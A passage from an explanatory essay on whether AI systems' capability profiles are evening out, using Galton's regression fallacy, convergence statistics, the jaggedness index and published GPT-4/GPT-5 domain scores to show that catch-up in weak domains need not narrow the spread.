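### Noise and real fluctuations

Friedman had been working on this problem since the 1940s, when he and Simon Kuznets studied the incomes of the same individuals in different years. To avoid the fallacy, he divided each income into a permanent part and a transitory part. This later helped him explain why people with low incomes spend a larger share of their income. Many people in the lowest income class are there because they are having an unusually bad year, and they spend according to what they normally earn.

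Transitory variation has two sources, measurement noise and real but temporary fluctuations, such as a bad year in a person's income, which even a perfect record would include. Suppose the variance of a group's recorded levels is 100 at each of two dates, with 70 from lasting differences, 20 from temporary fluctuations and 10 from noise. If the fluctuations and noise at one date are unrelated to those at the other, only the lasting differences are common to both dates, so the correlation between the recorded levels at the two dates is 70/100, or 0.7.

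| What the levels contain | Variance | Correlation between dates | Catch-up slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences, fluctuations and noise | 100 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Lasting differences and fluctuations | 90 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Lasting differences only | 70 | 1.00 | 0 |

Perfect measurement removes about a quarter of the slope. The rest comes from real changes, and still nothing has converged.

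Galton's heights allow a rough version of the same calculation. He often didn't know whether people had been measured with their shoes on, and he estimated that about half the records were wrong by more than two thirds of an inch. Measurement error would then account for about 15 percent of the variance in recorded heights. If the errors were independent, correcting for them would raise his ratio from 0.67 to about 0.79, so better measurement would have weakened the regression without removing it.

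Repeated runs of a benchmark can average out much of the noise in a capability profile. But if a developer skimps on image training for one model and makes up for it in the next, the first model will score poorly on vision however many times we test it, and the recovery will look like catch-up. Distinguishing that kind of fluctuation from real catch-up requires scores from several successive models.

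Noise can also distort Hotelling's test. The economist Moses Abramovitz pointed out to Friedman that comparing variances assumes the same amount of transitory variation at both dates. In the table, eliminating noise at the second date alone would cut the recorded standard deviation from 10 to 9.5, even if the true spread stayed the same. Friedman thought this problem was minor for the decades after the Second World War, but he conceded that better data might explain a significant part of the fall in spread between 1860 and 1940.

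### Quah's critique

Danny Quah reached a similar criticism independently of Friedman's note, in an MIT working paper dated May 1990. *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis* (Quah, 1993) argues that regressions of average growth on starting income all suffer from the fallacy, and that the slope can have any sign even when the distribution of incomes does not change. Quah's more direct methods pointed to divergence across countries.

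The claim about arbitrary signs does not hold for the plain regression if the variances at the two dates are equal, because the slope is then *r* − 1, which cannot be positive. A positive slope requires a different regression, or a distribution that is unchanging in some looser sense than having equal measured variances.

Adding another variable to the regression is enough. Call the variable *z*, and let $r_{0z}$ and $r_{1z}$ be its correlations with the starting and final levels. With equal variances, the slope on the starting level, holding *z* constant, is

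$$b_z = \frac{r - r_{0z}\,r_{1z}}{1-r_{0z}^2} - 1 .$$

With *r* still at 0.7, the slope is +0.09 if *z* has a correlation of 0.6 with the starting level and none with the final level. The slope is −0.59 if *z* has a correlation of 0.7 with both. The levels, and therefore their spread, are the same in both cases. This matters for growth economics because most cross-country estimates of convergence come from regressions with added variables.

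Chance can also make the slope positive when there are few units. If the scores of eight domains come from a process with a constant long-run variance and a correlation of 0.9 between dates, the expected slope is −0.1. But with normally distributed shocks and a typical starting spread, about one sample in four would have a positive slope. The measured variance would have risen in those samples, even though the process generating the scores had not changed.

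### The defence of beta-convergence

Barro and Sala-i-Martin distinguished the two concepts. In *Convergence*, published the same year as Friedman's note, they derived how the variance evolves and stated that a positive speed of convergence does not ensure a falling spread. Sala-i-Martin mentions in a footnote that some people call beta-convergence regression to the mean. He disagreed with Friedman and Quah about whether the spread is the only thing worth knowing.

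He thought mobility mattered at least as much as the overall spread. If poor countries could expect to become rich within a few years, he argued, a large gap between rich and poor at any one time might not trouble us. But his estimates implied that poor economies would stay poor for a long time, and he considered this more important than whether the spread was growing or shrinking. He also used examples from sport, asking what kept Barcelona and Real Madrid at the top of Spanish football, where they won the overwhelming majority of titles. In American basketball, he asked whether the draft, the system for allocating new players, had sped up the turnover of great teams.

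League rankings show what is right about this defence. Their spread is fixed, so the slope must be *r* − 1 and measures only regression to the mean. Hotelling was right that the negative sign is trivial, but the size of the slope still matters, because a league in which teams typically lose 30 percent of their lead over the average each season is very different from one in which they lose 2 percent.

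Noise is a problem for this use of the slope too, because it looks like mobility. One check is to compare periods of different lengths. If independent measurement errors produced the entire negative slope, the total slope would be the same over twenty years as over a hundred, since each error affects only its own date. For the American states, with broad region held constant, Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated speeds of 2.24 percent a year for 1880–1900 and 1.75 percent for 1880–1988. These speeds imply total slopes of about −0.36 over 20 years and −0.85 over 108. Incomes moved closer to the average as time passed, which fits Sala-i-Martin's view that measurement error was not the main source of the convergence.

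The check cannot show that the spread fell, because real shocks that fade over decades would also make the slope steeper over longer periods, even if the spread stayed constant. For the states, the evidence of narrowing is the measured fall in the standard deviation.

The argument about mobility did not persuade Quah. In *Twin Peaks*, Quah (1996) insists that convergence is about poor economies catching up with rich ones, so what matters is the whole distribution, not whether a single economy approaches its own steady state. Both sides found incomes diverging across a broad set of countries and converging across the American states, though Sala-i-Martin reports that Quah told him about the result for the states in conversation. They disagreed mostly about which question deserved the name "convergence".

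### What a catch-up slope can still establish

Galton's fallacy applies only to negative slopes. In a regression on starting level alone, a slope of zero or more still rules out a narrower spread. A negative slope has to be compared with *r* − 1, not with zero, to tell whether the spread narrowed.

A developer's report that a new model improved most in its predecessor's three weakest domains does not give *r* or the two standard deviations. Regression to the mean predicts that result even if the new model is as uneven across domains as its predecessor.

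## Measuring the spread across an AI system's domains

Benchmark scores have no common unit like the dollar, so a system that gets 60 percent on a mathematics test and 40 percent on a vision test may still be better at vision. We therefore need a common scale as well as a list of domains to look for sigma-convergence within one AI system.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a 2026 paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests basing the list of domains on theories of human cognition, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the work people use AI for. Theories of cognition offer a manageable ten to twenty broad abilities, but a high score for memory may not translate into useful work. Practical skills are easier to interpret but much harder to keep to a short list, as one European catalogue has about 14,000. Patterns of use shift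 with the economy. The choice affects the measured spread, because ten broad averages can hide unevenness that hundreds of narrow tasks would expose.

### The jaggedness index

For the common scale, Morris and colleagues use human performance. They convert the system's score on task *i* into

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the system's score, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of people's scores on the same task. The fraction is the number of human standard deviations by which the system beats or trails the average person. *C* is a cap, for instance 3, so a score 8 standard deviations above the human average counts as 3. This stops one vastly superhuman result from dominating the profile.

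The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped scores across the *N* tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}.$$

*J* is zero if the system is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. If *J* falls from one model generation to the next while the tasks, the human baselines and the cap stay the same, the system's profile shows sigma-convergence.

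Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid.

| | AIME 2025 | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 | *z* | Mean *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8) | | | |
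| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the two *z*-scores. The gap shrank from 3.0 to 1.8 because Gemini's visual reasoning improved much more than its mathematics, so *J* fell by 0.60. Morris and colleagues interpret this fall as Gemini becoming smoother.

### Evenness, rank and level

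These numbers allow three comparisons that are easy to confuse. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics with its visual reasoning shows how even its profile is. Comparing its 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with the older model's 41 percent shows which system is better at those puzzles. Comparing either model with people shows its level, which the mean *z*-score summarizes.

Only the comparison between domains within one system measures evenness, and the other two can change while evenness stays the same. If a system moves from one standard deviation below the human mean on every task to one above it, its mean *z* rises by 2 and *J* stays at zero. Coding scores could also converge across developers while all their systems remained poor at vision.

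Some statistics for unevenness compare systems and don't measure the spread within any one system's profile. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese language models, reports an "anisotropy index" of 0.74 over 22 capability dimensions. The index is one minus the average correlation between pairs of dimensions, with each correlation taken across models. A high value means that a model's standing in language is a poor guide to its standing in reasoning. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in language and 30, 20 and 10 in reasoning. The correlation is 1 and the index is 0, although every model has a gap of 60 points. If they instead score 52, 51 and 50 in language and 50, 51 and 52 in reasoning, the index is 2, its maximum, although no model has a gap of more than two points.

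*GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests strategic reasoning in games, measures variation within a single model without a human baseline. It subtracts the model's average strength from its result in each game, then divides by the standard deviation of payoffs when both players move at random. It then removes the part of these scaled results that a smooth function of five game characteristics can predict. The variance that remains after subtracting sampling noise shows how much the model's strength jumps between similar games.

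Subtracting the noise would improve the jaggedness index too. A perfectly even system, tested in many domains with a standard error of 0.3 human standard deviations in each, would show a *J* of about 0.3 from noise alone. But if the predictable part of the variation were also removed, a model that is reliably strong in one kind of game and weak in another could count as smooth, and a capability profile is meant to record such differences.

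### What two tasks can show

The Gemini example cannot separate the two kinds of convergence, because two tasks leave no scatter around the catch-up line. Mathematics gained 0.30 and visual reasoning gained 1.49, which gives a catch-up slope of −0.40. The invented systems A, B and C had the same slope but three different outcomes. In the Gemini example, the slope alone implies the observed fall in *J* to 60 percent of its old value.

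The two tests also limit *J* in ways unrelated to the system. A perfect score gives a *z*-score of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because the average person already solves most of the ARC puzzles. A system that answered everything correctly would therefore have a *J* of 0.47, and one that answered nothing correctly would have a *J* of 0.52, so the two would be about equally jagged by this measure. A system that solved every ARC puzzle could reach a *J* of zero only by scoring about 11.7 in mathematics, which is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

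The cap can also make uneven scores look even. Suppose a system's uncapped *z*-scores in two domains rise from 1 and 3 to 4 and 12. Their standard deviation grows from 1 to 4, but with a cap of 3, both later scores count as 3 and *J* falls from 1 to 0. Morris and colleagues concede that the cap is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, or using a measure based on medians, which extreme scores affect less.

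### Whose performance sets the scale

The ARC baseline comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of online crowd workers who attempted the puzzles. Its standard deviation of 22.8 points describes how success rates varied across 400 puzzles, but the index requires the variation across people. Most participants saw only five puzzles. Of those given the harder evaluation set, a third solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, so individual scores must have had a standard deviation of at least 33 points. Much of that variation was luck, because the test was so short, and underlying ability could vary much less.

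Since the right figure is unknown, it is worth seeing how much it matters:

| Assumed human standard deviation on ARC-AGI-1 | *J*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | *J*, Gemini 3 Pro | *J*, full marks on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 22.8 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The index falls in every row, by between 0.42 and 0.98. The human mean is also uncertain, because it depends on rules such as the number of attempts allowed. People had three attempts at each puzzle, and on the first alone they averaged 47.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 23.2 across puzzles. Using those figures lowers *J* to 1.14 for the older model and 0.56 for the newer one, but the change between them stays almost the same, at −0.58. In this example, the direction of change is much more reliable than either level.

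A bigger problem is that the two baselines describe different groups of people. Morris and colleagues call the AIME contestants experts, while the ARC participants were ordinary crowd workers. If ordinary adults also set the mathematics baseline, both models would probably score at the cap of 3, so the calculation would no longer show the improvement in mathematics, and *J* would go from 2.01 to 1.26.

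In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a design that would fix this. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities.) They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. The system's profile would show the percentage of that sample it outperforms in each faculty. So far they have published only hypothetical profiles, so there is no data for calculating a trend.

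Percentiles are a flawed measure of spread because they compress differences near the top. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, moving from two to three standard deviations above average lifts a system only from about the 98th percentile to the 99.9th. A system might start at the average in one domain and one standard deviation above it in another, then climb to 1.5 and 3 standard deviations above average. The gap between the two domains would grow from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations but shrink from 34 percentile points to less than 7.

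The design of a scale can also make AI's capabilities look even across domains. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) rated AI in nine domains on five-level scales. As of November 2024, four domains were at level 3 and five at level 2, a standard deviation of about half a level. The OECD's experts had written the scales so that the lower levels describe what AI has achieved and the upper levels describe what remains, and the OECD acknowledges that the narrow range is an indirect consequence. Each rating is also based on the leading systems in its domain, from language models to robot arms, so the nine ratings don't form one system's profile.

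### Points, ratios and logs

Analysts who lack a human baseline often work with raw percentages, and whether the scores appear to converge can then depend on the formula for spread. In an invented example, a system's vision score rises from 5 to 6, its law score from 40 to 80 and its coding score from 80 to 95. The standard deviation of the three scores rises, which indicates divergence, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) falls, which indicates convergence.

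| Measure of spread | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in points | 30.6 | 38.9 | wider |
| Standard deviation divided by mean score | 0.74 | 0.64 | narrower |
| Standard deviation of log scores | 1.18 | 1.26 | wider |
| Standard deviation of error rates divided by mean error rate | 0.53 | 0.98 | wider |

The standard deviation in points grew by 27 percent because the vision score barely moved. The mean grew by 45 percent, so the standard deviation divided by the mean fell. The standard deviation of the log scores, which depends on the ratios between scores, rose. Coding went from twice the law score to 1.2 times it, but law went from 8 times the vision score to 13 times, which outweighed the narrowing between coding and law.

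*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests the measure in the last row, where an error rate is the share of tasks a system fails. The measure suits people who rely on a system and care how often it fails. For them, raising a score from 90 to 95 percent halves the failures, although it adds only five points.

Logs cannot be used if any score is zero, because zero has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every score avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on the constant chosen. With scores of 0 and 50, the log gap is 3.9 after adding 1 and 6.2 after adding 0.1. A zero also does not usually mean that a system has no ability, since the test may contain no questions that are easy enough.

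No formula can settle which scale is right. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores mostly preserve the order of systems' abilities but not the size of the gaps between them. One example is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The essay puts it at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, an increase that exceeds all previous progress in AI combined when measured in minutes but is 1.3 doublings on a log scale. The essay also treats the human yardstick as one frame of reference among many, and imagines a bat scientist who finds that people have astonishing vision but terrible biosonar. Morris and colleagues accept that jaggedness is relative to people, and count a model with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses as smooth.

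### Will jaggedness last?

*A Definition of AGI* reports that current AI systems have a highly jagged profile across ten cognitive domains. Few people dispute that the systems are uneven, but people disagree about whether the unevenness is temporary.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the frontier of AI capability "is, and will likely remain, jagged". They describe jaggedness as a structural property of current architectures and ways of scaling up models. Part of their evidence is that some abilities seem to appear unpredictably as models grow, which other researchers have attributed to the choice of metric. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that the spread across domains will persist. The OECD also expects capabilities to keep advancing at different rates, up to and including any future AGI. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", likewise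 expects jaggedness to remain a big part of AI.

Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives more specific reasons. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and coding because a program can check the result, but a business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong. Domains also differ in how easily a model can get the context it needs. A codebase is text that anyone can paste into a model, while a colleague of Toner's who manages university finances has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call for an exception. Some settings, such as military ones, include opponents who try to make the system fail. Some work is also physical, including much laboratory research that looks purely intellectual.

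These are good reasons to expect domains to improve at different speeds. Whether the domains will also settle at different long-run levels is a separate question, and Toner doesn't claim that they will. She thinks continued jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things. Her argument is about the order in which capabilities arrive and how long the gaps between them last.

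The opposite view, as Morris and colleagues describe it, is that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses left. Toner reports a similar argument, that once AI can automate AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. She thinks many people expect jaggedness to fade, but she names only Leopold Aschenbrenner, citing a chart in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chart gives each model a single human level, so it can't show how a model's abilities vary across domains. It places GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher.

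Whether *J* falls depends largely on whether automated research would help the weakest domains most. At first it might help them least, because automated researchers, like human ones, would make progress most easily where results are quick to check. *J* could therefore stay high for years and still fall later. Toner would then be right about the transition, though her opponents would be right about the eventual outcome.

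The cap complicates the dispute further, because a *J* with a cap of 3 is zero by definition once a system is at least three human standard deviations above the human average in every domain. Anyone who expects AI to outperform people at everything by that much should expect this *J* to fall to zero, even if the differences above the cap are larger than ever.

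## Catch-up and spread in published AI profiles

*A Definition of AGI* scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), on the same ten domains, which is enough to calculate both a catch-up slope and a spread. Scores rose more on average in the domains where GPT-4 was weakest, but GPT-5's scores are more spread out across domains than GPT-4's.

### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard for AGI. Its domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth ten points, and the ten scores add up to an "AGI Score" out of 100.

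| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New kinds of problem, planning, inferring what others think | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and altering text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 | 2 |
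| Long-term memory storage | Retaining newly learned information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 30 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Mathematics has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 earned both points in arithmetic, one each in algebra and probability, and none in geometry or calculus, while GPT-5 earned all ten.

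The scores in *A Definition of AGI* are less precise than benchmark percentages. The paper describes the tasks a system must be able to do but doesn't supply a fixed dataset, so people grade systems using the best tests available at the time and may disagree. Ten points represent the ability of a highly proficient, well-educated person, and ability beyond that adds no points.

### Catch-up with a wider spread

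*A Definition of AGI* publishes scores and totals, but no slope or standard deviation. The figures below are new calculations from its table.

GPT-4's mean score is 2.7, its variance is 7.21 and its spread is 2.69. GPT-5's mean is 5.7, its variance is 9.81 and its spread is 3.13, about 17 percent wider than GPT-4's.

The calculation of the catch-up slope starts by multiplying each domain's difference from the mean starting score by its gain's difference from the mean gain of 3. The ten products average −2.10. Dividing this by the starting variance gives *b* = −2.10/7.21 = −0.29. Domains therefore gained about 0.29 points less, on average, for each additional point at the start, which shows catch-up even though the spread widened.

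The variance equation shows how both happened:

$$9.81 = (1-0.291)^2 \times 7.21 + V_u = 3.62 + 6.19 .$$

Catch-up alone would have halved the variance and reduced the spread to 1.90. With that much catch-up, the spread would widen only if the variance of the scatter exceeded 3.59. It was 6.19, so the spread widened.

The inherited part, 3.62, comes mostly from GPT-4's extreme scores. General knowledge, far above the mean, accounts for 39 percent of it. The four domains in which GPT-4 scored zero account for another 40 percent, and reading and writing for 15 percent. The unexplained part comes from a different mix of domains:

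| Domain | Gain predicted by the line | Actual gain | Difference | Share of unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 3.8 | 0 | −3.8 | 23% |
| Mathematics | 2.6 | 6 | +3.4 | 18% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3.8 | 7 | +3.2 | 17% |
| Speed | 2.9 | 0 | −2.9 | 14% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 | 11% |
| Auditory processing | 3.8 | 6 | +2.2 | 8% |
| Reading and writing | 2.0 | 4 | +2.0 | 6% |
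| Working memory | 3.2 | 2 | −1.2 | 2% |
| General knowledge | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | under 1% |
| Visual processing | 3.8 | 4 | +0.2 | under 1% |

Almost half of the unexplained variance comes from memory storage, speed and memory retrieval, three domains that did not improve. Another 35 percent comes from the unusually large gains in mathematics and reasoning.

Of the four domains that started at zero, reasoning gained 7 points, auditory processing 6, visual processing 4 and memory storage none. No catch-up line could have predicted these differences, because all four domains started with the same score. In GPT-5, the standard deviation across these four domains alone is 2.68, almost exactly the standard deviation across all ten domains in GPT-4.

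Judging by the narrower scores, the gains and failures seem to have several different causes. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned all four points for speech recognition and two of the three for its voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgment or distinguishing speech sounds. It still earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts), which kept its retrieval score at 4. Its speed score stayed the same, partly because several of the tests involve images or sound, which GPT-5 handles slowly.

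### Changing the list of domains

The list has only ten domains, so a single choice about which to include or how to weight them can change the result. The table below repeats the calculation with other lists and weights.

| Version of the profile | Slope *b* | GPT-4 spread | GPT-5 spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, equal weights | −0.29 | 2.69 | 3.13 |
| Without long-term memory storage | −0.47 | 2.67 | 2.62 |
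| Memory storage and retrieval combined | −0.37 | 2.66 | 2.88 |
| Without visual and auditory processing | −0.14 | 2.60 | 3.44 |
| Reynolds's weights | −0.33 | 2.82 | 3.05 |
| 47 narrower abilities | −0.36 | 4.01 | 4.25 |

If long-term memory storage is removed, the spread narrows very slightly instead of widening. None of the other nine domains has this effect when removed on its own. There is little reason to leave memory storage out, since *A Definition of AGI* calls it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. But there is a reasonable case for merging it with retrieval, because Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats the two as one broad ability. If the merged domain's score is the average of the two, the spread still widens, but by half as much.

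Much of the catch-up came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. The slope halves in the row that excludes these two domains. Part of what looks like general catch-up among weak domains therefore came from OpenAI giving its models new kinds of input and output.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that retains nothing lacks something essential to general intelligence. He suggests weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people: 14 percent for reasoning; 13 each for knowledge and for mathematics; 12 each for working memory and for reading and writing; 8 each for visual and for auditory processing; 7 each for memory storage and for memory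 retrieval; and 6 for speed.

The spread widens less with Reynolds's weights. But these weights fit poorly with his argument, because they give memory storage less than the 10 percent it has under equal weighting. If its weight instead doubles to 20 percent and the other nine domains share the rest equally, the spread grows from 2.67 to 3.45. Reynolds describes his weights as illustrative and expects other researchers to choose different ones.

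The last row uses the 47 narrower abilities that make up the ten domains. Each is scored as a share of its available points, scaled to ten, and weighted by those points. The spread is much larger for both models because averaging within domains hides a lot of unevenness. In visual processing, for instance, GPT-5 earned two of the four points for perception and two of the three for generation, but none for visual reasoning or scanning.

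*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reuses the profile but gives GPT-5 a total of 58, not 57. Whichever domain gets the extra point, GPT-5's spread is between 2.96 and 3.25, still above GPT-4's.

### When the ratio falls

The spread between domains divided by the mean score falls from 0.99 for GPT-4 to 0.55 for GPT-5, so the profile appears to become much more even by this measure. GPT-5's gaps are wider in points, but its average score is more than twice as high.

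When each score is expressed as a share of its model's mean, the corresponding slope is −0.66, so catch-up outweighs the scatter on this scale.

The standard deviation in points is a better measure than the ratio of whether the scores are becoming more even, because the ratio falls whenever the average rises and the gaps stay the same. If we added three points to every GPT-4 score, ignoring the ceiling of ten, the gaps would not change but the ratio would drop to 0.47, which is lower than GPT-5's actual ratio. The result also reverses if we divide the spread by the average shortfall from full marks instead. That shortfall was 7.3 points for GPT-4 and 4.3 for GPT-5, so the spread relative to it rises from 0.37 to 0.73.

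### Task lengths on a log scale

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Time horizons have no built-in maximum, which makes it easier to compare growth across domains. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on a log scale.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on its own tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

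Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng compared these domains in 2025. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), horizons for computer use, in which a model operates a graphical interface, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but all were growing at similar rates. Their colleague joelbkr, in *Straight lines on graphs*, calls the growth rates "strikingly similar across task distributions". He considers it useful to start by assuming that all capabilities improve at the same pace, though he does not believe this is literally true.

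If the growth rates were equal, the catch-up slope on the log scale would be zero. Computer use would improve quickly without gaining on software. The log spread would stay the same, but the gap in minutes would keep growing. Suppose the horizon is 2 hours in software and 2 minutes in computer use. After three doublings, the horizons are 16 hours and 16 minutes. The software horizon is still 60 times as long, but the difference has grown from just under 2 hours to almost 16.

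The gap can also be expressed in time. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon on its own tasks has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. Computer use would reach today's software horizon in 2.9 to 3.6 years at the slower rate, or 1.9 to 2.4 years at the faster one. If the software horizon grew at the same rate over that period, it would still be 40 to 100 times longer.

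"Similar" rates could still allow some catch-up. If computer use doubled every five months and software every six, a 60-fold gap would shrink to about 45-fold in a year and take nearly 15 years to close. Detecting a difference that small requires precise estimates of each domain's doubling time, so the evidence from Kwa and Cheng counts against rapid catch-up in computer use but does not rule out slow catch-up.

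Newer cybersecurity data show how hard it has become to measure a leading domain. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without this limit, the models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. Its longer estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more. If the tests understate capability in the strongest domain but measure a weaker one correctly, the gap will look too small, and the weaker domain may appear to catch up.

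Human working time may also be the wrong unit for some domains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) raises this possibility for robotics. A task that takes a person a few seconds can be very hard for a robot, so a short time horizon in robotics may partly reflect how easy physical tasks are for people.

### Does the order of strengths persist?

The order of the ten domains changed quite a lot between GPT-4 and GPT-5. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics stayed near the top. Reasoning and auditory processing, which had tied for last, rose to fourth and fifth, while speed fell from fifth to ninth. The correlation between the two models' domain scores is 0.61, and the correlation between their ranks is 0.53.

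Testing each model only once makes it hard to judge how much of this reordering would last. Reynolds proposes retesting the same system after a delay or without its usual aids, then correlating the new profile with the original. If GPT-4's profile correlated only 0.6 with itself on a retest, the change between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be weak evidence of lasting shifts in their relative strengths. If the retest correlation were 0.95, most of the reordering would probably be real.

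*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measures how well the stated confidence of 33 models separates their right answers from their wrong ones in different subjects. It then subtracts each model's average, so its profile shows only where it does better or worse than its own average. Profiles were more similar within model families (average correlation 0.41) than between them (0.09), but the profiles of individual models were unreliable. These are also not capability profiles, because a model can be very good at recognizing its mistakes in a subject where it makes many.

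In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities, including memory, planning and social understanding. They rated the difficulty of test questions from 0 to 5, guided by how many people could meet each level of demand. Capability levels varied more between abilities than between model families, so developers may be producing systems with many of the same strengths and weaknesses. If those patterns persist in later models, they would fit conditional catch-up, in which some abilities level off lower than others, better than movement towards one common level.

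## Why the lowest benchmark scores can rise fastest without evening out

Researchers usually introduce a benchmark when current AI systems fail most of it. Scores then rise until the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says this tends to take one to three years. Fast gains from a low start are therefore normal, and they can appear in a capability profile without the system's abilities becoming more even.

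### Equal progress on an S-shaped curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare AI models that had never taken the same tests. They gave each model *m* a single capability number, $C_m$, and each benchmark *k* a difficulty, $D_k$, and a slope, $\alpha_k$. The expected score is then

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_k (C_m - D_k)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

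A model's benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Much weaker models score close to zero and much stronger ones score close to 100, so scores change most in between. The slope is steep if the benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of the others.

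The curve becomes a straight line if we replace the score *p* with its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_k (C_m - D_k) .$$

A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 88 percent about 2 and 12 percent about −2. If two benchmarks have the same slope, any rise in capability adds the same number of log-odds to both. Here is a system that gains 2 log-odds per period on three invented benchmarks:

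| Date | Hard | Medium | Easy | Spread | Catch-up slope since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 12 | 5 | |
| 2 | 1.8 | 12 | 50 | 21 | +3.00 |
| 3 | 12 | 50 | 88 | 31 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 50 | 88 | 98 | 21 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 88 | 98 | 99.8 | 5 | −0.75 |

Between dates 3 and 4, the lowest score gains 38 percentage points and the highest gains 10. The spread falls from 31 to 21, so the percentages show both beta-convergence and sigma-convergence. Between dates 1 and 3, the percentages diverge because the hard benchmark is still on the flat bottom of its curve. But the system has only one capability number, so it has no separate strengths and weaknesses to even out, and neighbouring benchmarks are 2 log-odds apart at all five dates.

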